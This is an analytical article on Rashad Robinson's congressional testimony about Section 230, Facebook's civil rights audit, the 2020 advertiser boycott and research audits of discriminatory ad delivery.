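# Rashad Robinson's congressional testimony on tech platforms, algorithms and civil rights

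## Robinson's appearances before Congress and the law at issue

Rashad Robinson is an American civil rights campaigner who led Color Of Change, an online racial justice organisation, from 2011 to 2024. On 1 December 2021 he told a House subcommittee that companies such as Facebook had given employers, landlords and lenders ways to get around civil rights laws, and that only binding rules would stop this. Much of the argument at that hearing was about Section 230, the 1996 law that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. Robinson also testified to a House committee on lending in March 2021 and gave a statement on artificial intelligence to a Senate forum in 2023.

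James Rucker and Van Jones founded Color Of Change in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, to give Black Americans a stronger political voice through email and online campaigns. The group often presses companies that fund or serve its opponents. In 2009 it urged advertisers to leave Glenn Beck's programme on Fox News, and it later persuaded Mastercard, PayPal and other businesses to stop taking payments for white nationalist groups. Robinson became president in 2011 and launched an advertiser boycott of Facebook in 2020. He told the House in *Testimony of Rashad Robinson, President of Color of Change* (December 2021) that he had negotiated for years with executives at Facebook, Google, Twitter and Airbnb, including Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. He also co-chaired the Aspen Institute's Commission on Information Disorder, which published its recommendations on misinformation shortly before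 he testified. He left Color Of Change in December 2024, and in July 2026 Random House published his book *From Presence to Power*, about the difference between winning attention and gaining the power to change rules.

### The appearances

| Date | Body | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2021 | House Committee on Financial Services | Racial equity in housing and financial services | Testimony at a full committee hearing, held by video |
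| 1 December 2021 | House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Communications and Technology | Changes to Section 230 | Testimony at a subcommittee hearing |
| 8 November 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum | Privacy and liability | Written statement for a closed meeting, not a committee hearing |

In 2023 Robinson took part in one of nine private forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held because he thought ordinary committee hearings inadequate for the subject. Two of the forums took place on 8 November, one on elections and democracy and the other on privacy and liability. Robinson's *Statement to the United States Senate Insight Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives only the date, but *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists him among the sixteen participants in the privacy and liability forum and not among those in the elections forum.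 The privacy and liability forum met in the afternoon, with an hour for each subject, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023). Miller reports that the discussion of liability was largely about Section 230 and that many participants argued that the law should not cover generative AI. Robinson's written statement dealt with AI in policing, lending, housing and health care, and did not mention Section 230.

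This list excludes two documents that could be mistaken for Robinson's testimony. The first is *Testimony of Brandi Collins-Dexter* (Collins-Dexter, 2020), the testimony on disinformation that Color Of Change's senior campaign director gave to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June 2020. The second is a February 2023 letter from Robinson and colleagues, which the U.S. Senate printed in the record of a hearing on Gigi Sohn's nomination to the Federal Communications Commission.

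### Lending and pandemic relief, March 2021

Robinson's first testimony was about Black-owned businesses in the pandemic and had nothing to do with algorithms. He gave it at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on fair access to housing and financial services, according to the committee's staff memorandum, *Justice for All* (2021). In *Testimony of Rashad Robinson, President of Color of Change* (March 2021), he relied mainly on two surveys that his organisation had run with partners.

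Color Of Change and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, surveyed small business owners in April and May 2020. Slightly more than one in five Black owners and just over one in ten Latino owners had received the help they asked for. About two-thirds had received nothing or were still waiting, and almost half expected to close within six months. Another survey in August and September, with the Main Street Alliance, found that 37% of Black owners had received the full amount they requested. Banks administered the Paycheck Protection Program, the main federal relief scheme for small firms, and the survey found that 44% of white applicants had a reply within two weeks, compared with 33% of Black applicants.

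Robinson concluded from these figures that "whether official or not, this was bank policy". He said banks had served white owners first and ignored most Black ones. The surveys show a gap, but an advocacy group commissioned them, and the numbers he gave do not account for the size of a business or its history with a bank. An Associated Press analysis that he cited offered more than one explanation. Many minority-owned firms had struggled to find a bank that would take their application, and the programme's terms had put others at a disadvantage.

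He then asked Congress to judge laws by three tests. The first was whether they sent money to the communities that discrimination had harmed, preferably as grants, which 57% of the Black and Latino owners in the spring survey said would help them most. The second was measured results, with every policy that distributes federal money evaluated for its effect on racial inequality. The third was enforcement, since a ban on lending discrimination does little if regulators lack the staff and tools to apply it. He raised all three again when he discussed technology. In December 2021 he called racial equity the best measure of whether the internet had become safe, and asked for budgets and staffing plans at the agencies that enforce civil rights law. In 2023 he again pressed for enforcement mechanisms and dedicated resources.

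### Four terms

The relief figures also illustrate the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact, on which much of civil rights law depends. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a bank puts an application at the bottom of the pile because the owner is Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. If a bank deals with its existing borrowers first and few of them are Black, the rule may have a disparate impact even though nobody looked at race, unless the bank has an adequate reason for it. Either practice could lead to longer waits for Black applicants, so a survey of waiting times cannot show which one occurred.

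Online advertising requires a similar distinction between ad targeting, which is the advertiser's choice of who may be shown an advertisement, and ad delivery, which is the platform's automated choice of who within that group actually sees it. If an employer tells Facebook to show a job advertisement only to men, that is targeting. If the employer asks for all adults in a city, but Facebook's software predicts that men are more likely to click and shows it mostly to them, the skew comes from delivery. The audience may be nearly the same in both cases, though in the second the employer never asked for it. Robinson used "ad targeting" for both in his December testimony, but he did distinguish what advertisers choose from what Facebook's own algorithms do.

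### Section 230 and the courts

A person harmed in one of these ways might sue the platform. Whether a court would hear the claim depends in part on Section 230, which grew out of a dispute about defamation.

In the early 1990s, Prodigy ran online bulletin boards and used software and staff to delete offensive notes. After a user accused the investment firm Stratton Oakmont of crimes on one of the boards, the firm sued Prodigy. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it had chosen to exercise editorial control. The ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate their boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year in response, according to *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memorandum for the December hearing.

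Section 230 has two protections. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects good-faith decisions to restrict material that the provider considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects supplying filtering tools to others. Neither subsection covers content that the platform itself creates. The law makes exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, a statute on the privacy of electronic communications, and certain laws on prostitution and sex trafficking, but not for civil suits under the civil rights laws.

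A federal appeals court's 1997 decision in *Zeran v. America Online* gave (c)(1) much of its breadth. An anonymous AOL user had advertised shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call a number Zeran used for his business. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, which said it would remove the post, but similar posts kept appearing over the next four days. He argued that a company that knows about a harmful post has a duty to take it down promptly, warn its subscribers and screen for more.

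The court disagreed, holding that Section 230 bars suits over a publisher's traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. Zeran's argument about notice had some basis in older law, under which a distributor, such as a bookshop, can be liable for a defamatory statement it knows about. But the court called distributor liability "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability" and ruled it out as well. After *Zeran*, a platform could leave up an unlawful post it knew about and keep its immunity.

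The immunity is stronger because platforms usually raise it in a motion to dismiss, before the plaintiff has any right to see internal documents. A judge who accepts it ends the case without asking whether the platform did anything wrong. Early dismissal spares defendants the expensive part of litigation and, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee staff pointed out, helps keep the workings of platforms out of public view. This is especially difficult for anyone alleging a skew in ad delivery, because much of the evidence would be inside the company.

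The main limit came from a housing case against Roommates.com, which matched people looking for shared homes. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children, and what they preferred in a roommate. A fair housing group sued under federal and state law. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site was partly responsible for this content because it wrote the questions, made users choose from answers it supplied, and built a search system that steered people based on their answers. The court said a platform "develops" content when it contributes materially to what makes that content unlawful, but not when it merely offers "neutral tools", such as a search box in which users type their own criteria.

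The ruling settled only whether the suit could go forward. Four years later the same court decided for Roommates.com, holding that the fair housing laws do not cover a person's choice of roommate. A defendant without immunity can still win, because the plaintiff needs a cause of action, meaning a legal wrong for which a person may sue.

Later plaintiffs argued that algorithms do what the Roommates.com questionnaire did, and mostly failed. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued over a website after her son died from heroin laced with fentanyl. The site's software recommended discussion groups, including one about heroin, and had emailed him when another user answered his request for drugs. The Ninth Circuit called the recommendations and notifications neutral tools. Another appeals court said much the same that year about Google and other search engines, which had converted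 scam locksmiths' false addresses into map pins. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of attacks by Hamas argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown the group's posts to sympathetic readers. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that arranging and distributing other people's information is part of publishing, whether or not an algorithm does it.

Some judges were dissatisfied with this. Robert Katzmann, dissenting in part in *Force*, would have allowed claims based on the connections an algorithm makes between people, and suggested that Congress revisit the law. In a 2021 case about Google and ISIS, Ronald Gould complained that Congress was neglecting the issue. Also in 2021, the Ninth Circuit let a claim against Snap proceed. The parents of teenagers killed in a car crash said that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed had encouraged fast driving. The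 court reasoned that they were suing over the product's design, not over anything a user had published.

These decisions leave a civil rights plaintiff with an awkward choice of which case to use as a comparison. A menu that lets landlords exclude Black people looks quite like the Roommates.com questionnaire, but a delivery algorithm that applies the same formula to every advertisement looks more like the recommendations in *Dyroff*, even if the outcome is just as unequal.

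### The hearing of 1 December 2021

By the time Robinson testified, Congress had narrowed the immunity only once, through a 2018 law on sex trafficking that exposed websites to new criminal charges and civil suits. Critics said the law had pushed sex workers into more dangerous situations. By March 2021, federal prosecutors had brought one case under the law's new criminal provision.

Internal Facebook documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave the subject new urgency. The committee's chairman said in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery of Chairman Frank Pallone, Jr* (2021) that platforms had played down research on harm to teenage girls, and that executives had rejected remedies for algorithms they knew were amplifying divisive content. Robinson related the documents to his own conversation with Zuckerberg during the protests of 2020. According to Robinson, Zuckerberg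 told him that Facebook's internal data did not show the harms to Black users that he described, while the company's own researchers were raising alarms.

The committee invited two panels. The first, on harms, included Haugen, Robinson, James Steyer of the children's media group Common Sense Media, and Kara Frederick of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The second, on Section 230, had six lawyers and policy specialists, including Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against online abuse, and Eugene Volokh of UCLA. Haugen warned members against "a long, drawn out debate over the minutiae" of competing bills, according to PBS's *House hearing on social media reforms with Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen*.

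The subcommittee was considering four bills, each of which would withdraw Section 230 immunity in particular circumstances. Robinson endorsed three of them, the Civil Rights Modernization Act, the SAFE TECH Act and the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, and did not mention the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act. Pallone said that none of the four imposed liability on platforms and that they only limited a defence. Democrats sponsored all four. Republicans had released discussion drafts in July but had not introduced them as bills. Pallone regretted this because one draft, like the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, would have removed immunity for algorithmic recommendations.

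## Robinson's case for binding rules over self-regulation

Robinson supported the three bills because he did not believe that technology companies would fix these problems voluntarily. He told the subcommittee that Congress should act when an industry "generates the greatest profits only by causing the greatest harm", and that the big technology companies were such an industry. He said their executives knew what content they were promoting and often ignored warnings from their staff because that content kept users engaged, which brought in money.

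He said the harm fell most heavily on Black people, women and girls, and other groups that earlier industries had exploited. Online advertising let businesses discriminate, and health misinformation primed people to buy miracle cures. Platforms promoted white nationalist posts while removing Black users who talked about racism. He also counted it as discrimination when harassment drove some people out of online spaces that others could enjoy freely.

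Robinson said the companies had hidden these effects, much as oil and tobacco companies had lied about their products. He wanted Congress to "skip the part where we wait 40 years" before acting on the truth. He concluded that "self-regulation means no regulation". A company has little reason to stop a harmful practice that makes money, and outsiders cannot easily force it to stop if the company holds the evidence.

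The word "only" in Robinson's first step is too strong, because platforms also need advertisers, many of whom do not want to appear beside hateful posts. But his conclusion depends just on the weaker claim that some harmful practices are profitable enough for companies to keep them.

### The conversation with Zuckerberg

Robinson's main evidence of concealment was his conversation with Zuckerberg in 2020, and he cited an Associated Press report to show that Facebook's researchers had known otherwise. *Facebook watched as Trump ignited hate, leaked documents say* (Seitz, 2021) described an internal memo of 5 June 2020 about a post by President Trump. On 28 May, three days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Trump had written that "when the looting starts the shooting starts". Facebook staff found that user reports of violent content then rose fivefold and reports of hate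 speech tripled. The company's software calculated with almost 90% certainty that the post broke its rule against inciting violence, yet Zuckerberg had said publicly on 29 May that it broke no rule.

This supports a narrower charge than the one Robinson made. The memo shows that evidence inside Facebook conflicted with Zuckerberg's public position on one post, but it was not research on harm to Black users. Facebook replied that it could not separate the post's effect from the anger over Floyd's death. It also said that human reviewers, who had examined the post, were more accurate than the software. Robinson told Seitz that he and Zuckerberg had argued about whether the post violated the rules, a different subject from the one he described to Congress.

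The dates are also a problem. Protocol's *Seven years of toil*, a profile of Color Of Change, dates the call with Zuckerberg to 1 June, four days before the memo, so Zuckerberg could not have read it by then. Robinson may have meant a later conversation, since Zuckerberg met the organisers of the Facebook boycott in early July. Elsewhere in his testimony, Robinson described more relevant internal research, which found that Instagram's automated moderation was more likely to disable Black users' accounts. He did not say whether Zuckerberg knew about this research when they spoke.

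### Fake solutions and real ones

Robinson warned that the companies would welcome laws that copied their own policies, and he gave Congress three signs of such a "fake solution". One was a law that left users to protect themselves through notices, opt-ins or better digital literacy. He compared giving users "more control" to filling a supermarket with poison and calling it choice, and said it was a lie that an average consumer could understand and control how companies use personal data.

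Another sign was a "color blind" policy that ignored race even where the problem was racial. He said Facebook's supposedly race-blind moderation was less likely to remove the most extreme attacks on minorities than milder insults that might involve white people. This is a disparate impact argument applied to moderation. The remaining sign was trust in anything the companies said about themselves, including their progress reports.

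Robinson wanted platforms to be liable for the harm they enable, as drug companies are for their drugs. He asked for "well-vetted and targeted amendments" to Section 230 so that judges, juries and regulators could decide individual cases. He also asked Congress to fund enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, and by the federal housing, employment and justice agencies. He praised the committee for including money for an FTC privacy bureau in Build Back Better, a spending bill that the Senate never passed. He wanted the FTC to hire people with "deep civil rights expertise" because he thought it could not investigate effectively without them.

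His second demand was that regulators inspect and approve products before release, as they do with new drugs and car emissions. Independent auditors would test algorithms for bias and would have to consider everyone a product might affect. He pointed out that a company that tested a drug only on white men could miss its harm to Black women. He also asked for privacy laws to stop companies from training discriminatory algorithms on people's data, and for bans on some practices even if users had agreed to them.

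Finally, he asked for antitrust action. He said that ending the companies' concentration of power was "a necessary condition" for ending the damage, but he did not say whether Congress should break them up or restrict them in some other way. He also did not say who would choose the auditors under his audit proposal, how much bias would fail a product, or whether a start-up would face the same process as Facebook.

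### The 2023 statement on AI

In 2023 Robinson was more hopeful about technology. He suggested, for example, that AI could analyse police records to find patterns of bias, but he still wanted much the same kind of law. He asked for explainability, which means people can understand how an AI system works well enough to detect bias in it. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI nine days earlier, and Robinson urged Congress to turn it into enforceable law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which a president could not have done to a statute.

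Robinson also said that in policing, housing and health care, where he gave examples of biased decisions, institutions should use AI only once "stringent anti-discrimination safeguards" were in place. He wanted environmental rules for the training of large AI systems as well. He endorsed four bills, none of which Congress passed before its term ended in January 2025:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to assess the effects of automated systems that make important decisions about people.
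- The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have created a national privacy law.
- The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain.
- The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act would have set up a new federal regulator for large platforms.

The 2023 statement seems to contradict his 2021 testimony on notices and consumer literacy. He had dismissed both as ways of blaming the victims, but he later asked for a "digitally literate populace" and for information about AI systems similar to the contents label on food or the emissions figure beside a car's price.

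The two positions are compatible as policy. Food labels are useful partly because other laws keep unsafe food off the shelves, and Robinson wanted his labels alongside enforcement and safeguards. Information can also help people who cannot opt out of a product. For example, a tenant rejected by screening software can challenge the decision if she knows what data the landlord used. Robinson also reminded the senators that consumers were their constituents, who could press for better rules.

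His two descriptions of consumers are harder to reconcile. If the average person cannot understand what Facebook does with personal data, a label on a more complicated AI system may not help much, and he did not explain why it would. His recent writing is closer to the 2021 view. In the excerpt on the bookseller AALBC's page for *From Presence to Power* (2026), he argues that coverage of Hurricane Katrina blamed Black residents' choices and ignored the official decisions that had caused the disaster.

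### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook is the best test of Robinson's claim about self-regulation because it tried regulating itself for several years while civil rights groups watched closely. In May 2018 the company began a civil rights audit after those groups and some members of Congress urged it to. Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union executive, led the audit with Megan Cacace of the law firm Relman Colfax. They consulted more than 100 organisations and published three reports in two years. Robinson pressed Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, to publish the first results before the end of 2018. She agreed, although Facebook told Protocol that it had already decided to do so.

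In the final report of *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy and Cacace (2020) credited the company with broadening its rules against voter suppression, writing new ones against census interference, banning explicit praise of white nationalism, and agreeing to hire a vice-president for civil rights. They still found its approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and objected strongly to its decision to leave up three of Trump's posts, two of them about voting.

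Some of the details support Robinson's case. Facebook had stopped advertisers for housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or zip code, but it did so to settle lawsuits in March 2019. It had also agreed to add civil rights questions to some of its product reviews, but only one of those reviews was mandatory. The auditors wanted mandatory reviews for every product, carried out by people who could delay a launch. PBS reported that the auditors' recommendations were not binding, so Facebook was free to ignore them. Robinson complained in the Associated Press' *Facebook civil rights audit* that "what we get is recommendations that they end up not implementing".

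Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, gave a more favourable account. Meta (2021) counted 117 recommendations and actions from the audit and reported that it had implemented 65 of them. Another 42 were in progress or ongoing, and it was still considering eight and had rejected two. Meta was assessing its own work, and its total includes steps it had already taken during the audit. Even so, it had done much more by then than Robinson's remark of July 2020 suggests.

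Meta's civil rights team had nine people in a company of nearly 70,000, according to Axios' *Meta's civil rights chief aims to "turn the knob" for good* (2022). In *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021), The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights praised the company for the audit but urged Zuckerberg to give the team more power and resources.

Meta later reversed part of this work when it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. The auditors had welcomed that team because it looked for possible harms early in product development. In *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress*, Austin (2023), the head of the civil rights team, could still cite staff training, a public dataset for testing whether AI models are fair, and technology to distribute advertisements more equitably.

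The larger retreat came in January 2025, when within a week Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, loosened its rules on hate speech and cut its diversity programmes, and Roy Austin announced he was leaving, according to Axios (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta Retreats From Diversity and Inclusion, Appeasing Trump* (2025) reported that Meta also told staff they no longer had to seek out diverse suppliers. In 2021 Meta had listed its spending with such suppliers as part of its progress on the audit. The Verge's *Meta’s head of civil rights is leaving* reported that Austin wrote that members of his team would "continue their work" elsewhere in the company.

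Zuckerberg presented the new content rules as a return to free expression. The Meta civil rights advisory group (2025), whose outside member organisations had advised the company for years, replied that Meta had not consulted it. The group predicted that the rules would reduce free speech because abuse would drive people off the platforms.

Meta could not drop its new system for distributing advertisements so easily, because it had agreed to build it in a June 2022 settlement with the Justice Department. The settlement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026, and an outside firm checked the results. Robinson was right that self-regulation would depend on what the company's leaders wanted, but wrong to call it no regulation at all, since Facebook's voluntary measures did change its conduct for a time.

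This comparison is limited, however, because much of what Meta dropped in 2025 concerned lawful speech, and the First Amendment would have prevented Congress from imposing most of those rules. For fact-checking and most hate speech, the realistic alternative to Meta's own rules was to have none. Robinson's case is stronger for advertising, product reviews and audits, where Congress has more room to legislate.

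### The advertiser boycott

Robinson said he left the call of 1 June 2020 thinking a boycott was necessary. Sleeping Giants, a group that urges brands to stop advertising on extremist sites, had already suggested one. The campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, asked companies to stop buying advertisements on Facebook during July. Its ten demands included permanent civil rights staff and processes at Facebook, the removal of white supremacist groups, and an end to politicians' exemption from fact-checking.

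More than 1,000 of Facebook's more than nine million advertisers joined the boycott, according to The New York Times' *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook's revenue for the quarter still rose 22%, to $21.5 billion. Even the biggest brands had limited influence, as Hill (2025) notes in *Stop hate for profit* that Facebook had put its top 100 advertisers at less than 20% of revenue in 2019. Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the boycotters would be back "soon enough", and Protocol cites an estimate that 76% of them had returned in August.

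Some evidence suggests the boycott hurt more than the revenue figures indicate. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Devaux, 2025) compared one skincare brand's advertisements on Facebook and Instagram with those it ran through Microsoft. During the boycott, the share of Facebook and Instagram views that led to a click fell by about 19%, and the price of a thousand views fell by almost half. Both recovered after 19 August, when Facebook announced it had suspended thousands of groups, pages and accounts accused of spreading hate or conspiracy theories.

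Devaux concludes that hateful content had made the advertisements less effective and that the removals helped. If so, such content can cost a platform money, which weakens Robinson's claim that profit depends on harm. But advertisers were also returning in August, which alone would push prices up. The study covers a single brand. Devaux also reports that each click became more expensive, which is puzzling because a click should become cheaper if views cost half as much and the click rate falls by only a fifth.

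Facebook addressed some of the campaign's concerns. It banned Holocaust denial, photographs of people in blackface and posts promoting Jewish stereotypes, but it kept the exemption for politicians. Murphy attributed the changes of that period to the audit, the reaction to Floyd's killing, protests by Facebook's employees and the boycott together, and warned against crediting any one group. Hill found that Facebook used an alliance of advertisers and platforms as "a shield" against the campaign's more radical demands. The alliance wrote standards to protect brands but left out the campaign's opposition to racism. It suspended its work in 2024 after Elon Musk sued it.

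The organisers had also asked for an outside audit of whether Facebook kept advertisements away from harmful content. The Media Rating Council, an advertising industry body, finally accredited Facebook's and Instagram's feeds for this in June 2025. Three months later, Meta told the council it was leaving the annual audits, according to MediaPost's *Meta Loses MRC Accreditation For Instagram, Facebook Feeds*. The company said it was focusing more on checks by other firms.

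In Amanpour and Company's *Losing More Than We're Winning* (2026), a television interview about his book, Robinson mentioned the boycott as one of several campaigns that brought "wins and losses". By his own test of power, "the ability to change the rules", the boycott won less than it seemed to at the time, because Facebook changed some of its rules but could still change them back.

### Approval before release

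Robinson's demand for approval before release is the hardest part of his programme to defend. A drug's formula stays the same after a regulator approves it, but a social network changes its software constantly. If every update needed approval, the company would be slower to fix problems, including bias. If only the first version needed it, the approval would soon be out of date. Facebook's audit took two years, with three full-time staff and more than 15 others helping part of the time, and it covered only the main Facebook app in the United States.

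Harm is also hard to define in advance. An emissions test measures a particular pollutant, but no similar test exists for the harm a news feed might do, and people disagree about what should count. Removing a post may look like protection to one person and censorship to another. Companies would also argue that the First Amendment bars a government agency from deciding whether a service that carries speech may open.

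Large companies could afford the approval process most easily. Facebook can pay lawyers and auditors for years, while a new competitor may run out of money before it has any customers. The rule could therefore protect the companies whose power Robinson wanted antitrust law to reduce.

Careful drafting could answer some of these objections. Congress could exempt small companies, require a new review only after a major change, and focus on harms that the law already defines. In the advertising settlement, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on specific targets, and the outside firm checked compliance repeatedly. Repeated checks suit changing software better than a single approval. Robinson's narrower 2023 proposal is easier to defend because a hospital can test whether a tool recommends the same care for equally sick Black and white patients before using it.

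Governments have so far moved towards audits of AI developers. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments come from a voluntary accord the companies signed with Trump in September, so by Robinson's standard they are still self-regulation. Meta's withdrawal from the advertising audits shows how easily a company can leave a voluntary arrangement.

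Illinois has gone further with a new law that *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models. The audits, which begin in 2028, will be compulsory, as Robinson wanted, but an annual audit does not require a company to get approval before it releases a product. The law is also aimed at AI developers, not at the advertising and ranking systems he criticised in 2021.

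## Discriminatory advertising and the reach of civil rights law

Robinson (2021) accused Facebook of discrimination in both ad targeting and ad delivery. He said its targeting tools had let employers hide job ads from women and landlords hide housing ads from Black people, and that its delivery algorithms discriminated even when the advertiser did not intend to.

### Exclusion by advertisers

The evidence for the targeting claim is strong, although Robinson did not always cite the best of it. In 2016 ProPublica's journalists bought a housing advertisement and excluded users by "ethnic affinity", a category that Facebook inferred from the pages and posts people liked. ProPublica later recalled that Facebook had promised to catch such advertisements. The journalists tried again a year later. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, the Harvard study by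 Zang that Robinson cited, reports that Facebook approved every advertisement within three minutes. These tests showed that a landlord could exclude people in this way, and Washington State's attorney general then found real advertisements that did so, after a 20-month investigation.

Robinson's statement that landlords could restrict advertisements to "non-Black people only" is slightly too exact, because Facebook's affinity groups only approximated race. Facebook removed these groups in August 2020 but kept similar options based on cultural interests. Zang found that the "African-American Culture" option contained 75% fewer white users than the old African American group, which may have allowed advertisers to discriminate more precisely.

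Robinson also said that Facebook had enabled employers to advertise "only to men". He attached a dataset and a newspaper report, but both concern the same study of ad delivery, in which researchers targeted men and women alike. Better support comes from charges that the American Civil Liberties Union, a trade union and a law firm filed in September 2018 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. The three groups accused Facebook and ten employers of showing job advertisements only to younger men. In 2019 the commission found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law by excluding women, older workers or both.

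### How an auction can skew an audience

The delivery claim depends on how Facebook decides which advertisement to show. Each time a user's screen has a free slot, the company runs an automatic auction among the advertisers whose targeting includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the score that decides the winner:

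total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer targets all adults in a city and bids $10 for a click. The software predicts a 2% chance that a particular man will click and a 1% chance that an equally qualified woman will. If the quality score is 0.05 for both, the job advertisement scores 0.25 for him and 0.15 for her. A shoe shop's advertisement scores 0.20 for each of them, so it loses to the job advertisement for him but beats it for her. With these numbers, the job advertisement will lose every auction to reach her, even though the software predicted only that she was half as likely to click.

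Prices can skew an audience too. If other advertisers bid more for women, an employer with a small budget will reach mostly men. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran identical Facebook advertisements on daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones.

### The audits Robinson cited

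Ali and colleagues then tested whether an advertisement's content changed who saw it. They aimed advertisements for eleven kinds of job at the same people, at the same time and with the same budget, using five photographs for each job. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so they built the audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some areas and Black voters from others. They then inferred viewers' race from their location.

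In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, ads for supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs to one that was 75% Black. The ads targeted the same people and faced the same competing bids, so neither factor can explain the differences in who saw them.

The housing results are less clear. The audiences ranged from about 51% to 72% Black. The most heavily Black audience saw luxury rentals, but its make-up was about the same as that of the audience for a plain link to Google. The whitest audience saw cheap houses for sale. These results show that content affects who sees a housing advertisement, but not that Black users missed the better homes.

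In another experiment, Ali and colleagues made photographs almost completely transparent, so that people saw a white square but the picture remained in the file. Among all US users, advertisements with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for feminine ones. Viewers could not see the pictures, so their reactions could not explain the difference, and Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself.

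Facebook could still argue that its software showed job ads to the people qualified for them, which employment law allows. Researchers at the University of Southern California tested this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021). They paired jobs that had similar requirements but different proportions of male and female workers. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but most Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

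The advertisements reproduced the existing imbalance in all nine trials on Facebook, while only one of nine trials on LinkedIn showed a statistically significant difference. The researchers had set the Facebook advertisements to reach people likely to apply. When they set them to reach as many people as possible instead, the skew shrank but was still significant in seven trials.

This design controls for qualifications but not for interest. If women in the audience were more interested in delivering groceries than pizza, accurately predicting clicks would produce the same pattern. That difference might explain the skew without making it lawful, since the exception in employment law is for qualifications a job requires. It is also unsettled whether that law applies to advertising platforms.

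Robinson's other two studies concern a tool that falls between targeting and delivery. An advertiser gives Facebook a list of customers, and Facebook finds similar people, called a Lookalike audience. After a 2019 lawsuit settlement, Facebook made a version for housing, job and credit advertisements that ignored age, sex, zip code and several other details. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared the two versions using lists of New York voters. With an all-female list, the ordinary tool produced an audience that was 96.1% female, and the version that ignored sex produced one that was 91.2% female.

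Removing sex from the data made little difference because people's other online behaviour still reveals it. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. Zang found the same kind of skew by race in both tools in 2020 and again in 2021, when one Lookalike audience was 94% African American. These results support Robinson's warning about "color blind" policies, though in both studies the skew began with the list the advertiser supplied.

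### Newer audits

Research since 2024 has extended these findings to education, public services and Google. In 2024, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* used the voter-record method to compare ads for public and for-profit colleges. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users.

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that advertised help for small businesses through Google. The agency wanted an audience that was half women, but between April and November 2024 Google repeatedly favoured users it had labelled male. The researchers then split the budget into separate campaigns, including one that could reach people whose sex Google had not inferred. This reduced the skew and cost less than targeting men and women separately. But housing, job and credit advertisers cannot use this method, because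 platforms try to prevent discrimination by barring them from targeting by sex.

Outside audits may also understate the problem. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows mathematically that when researchers have to guess people's race, their mistakes can make the skew look smaller than it is.

### Cause and intent

Robinson said that Facebook's algorithms discriminated "by their very nature" and that this was "coded into their programming". The audits show that Facebook's own predictions helped produce the skew. But the researchers could see only which advertisements went in and who saw them, so they could not tell whether an engineer wrote a rule about race or sex, or whether the system used either as an input. A model can learn the pattern from past clicks without anyone intending it.

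The LinkedIn results also count against the phrase "by their very nature", because LinkedIn delivered the same kinds of job advertisement with almost no measurable skew. But they make Facebook's position harder to defend, because they suggest it could have delivered its ads with less skew.

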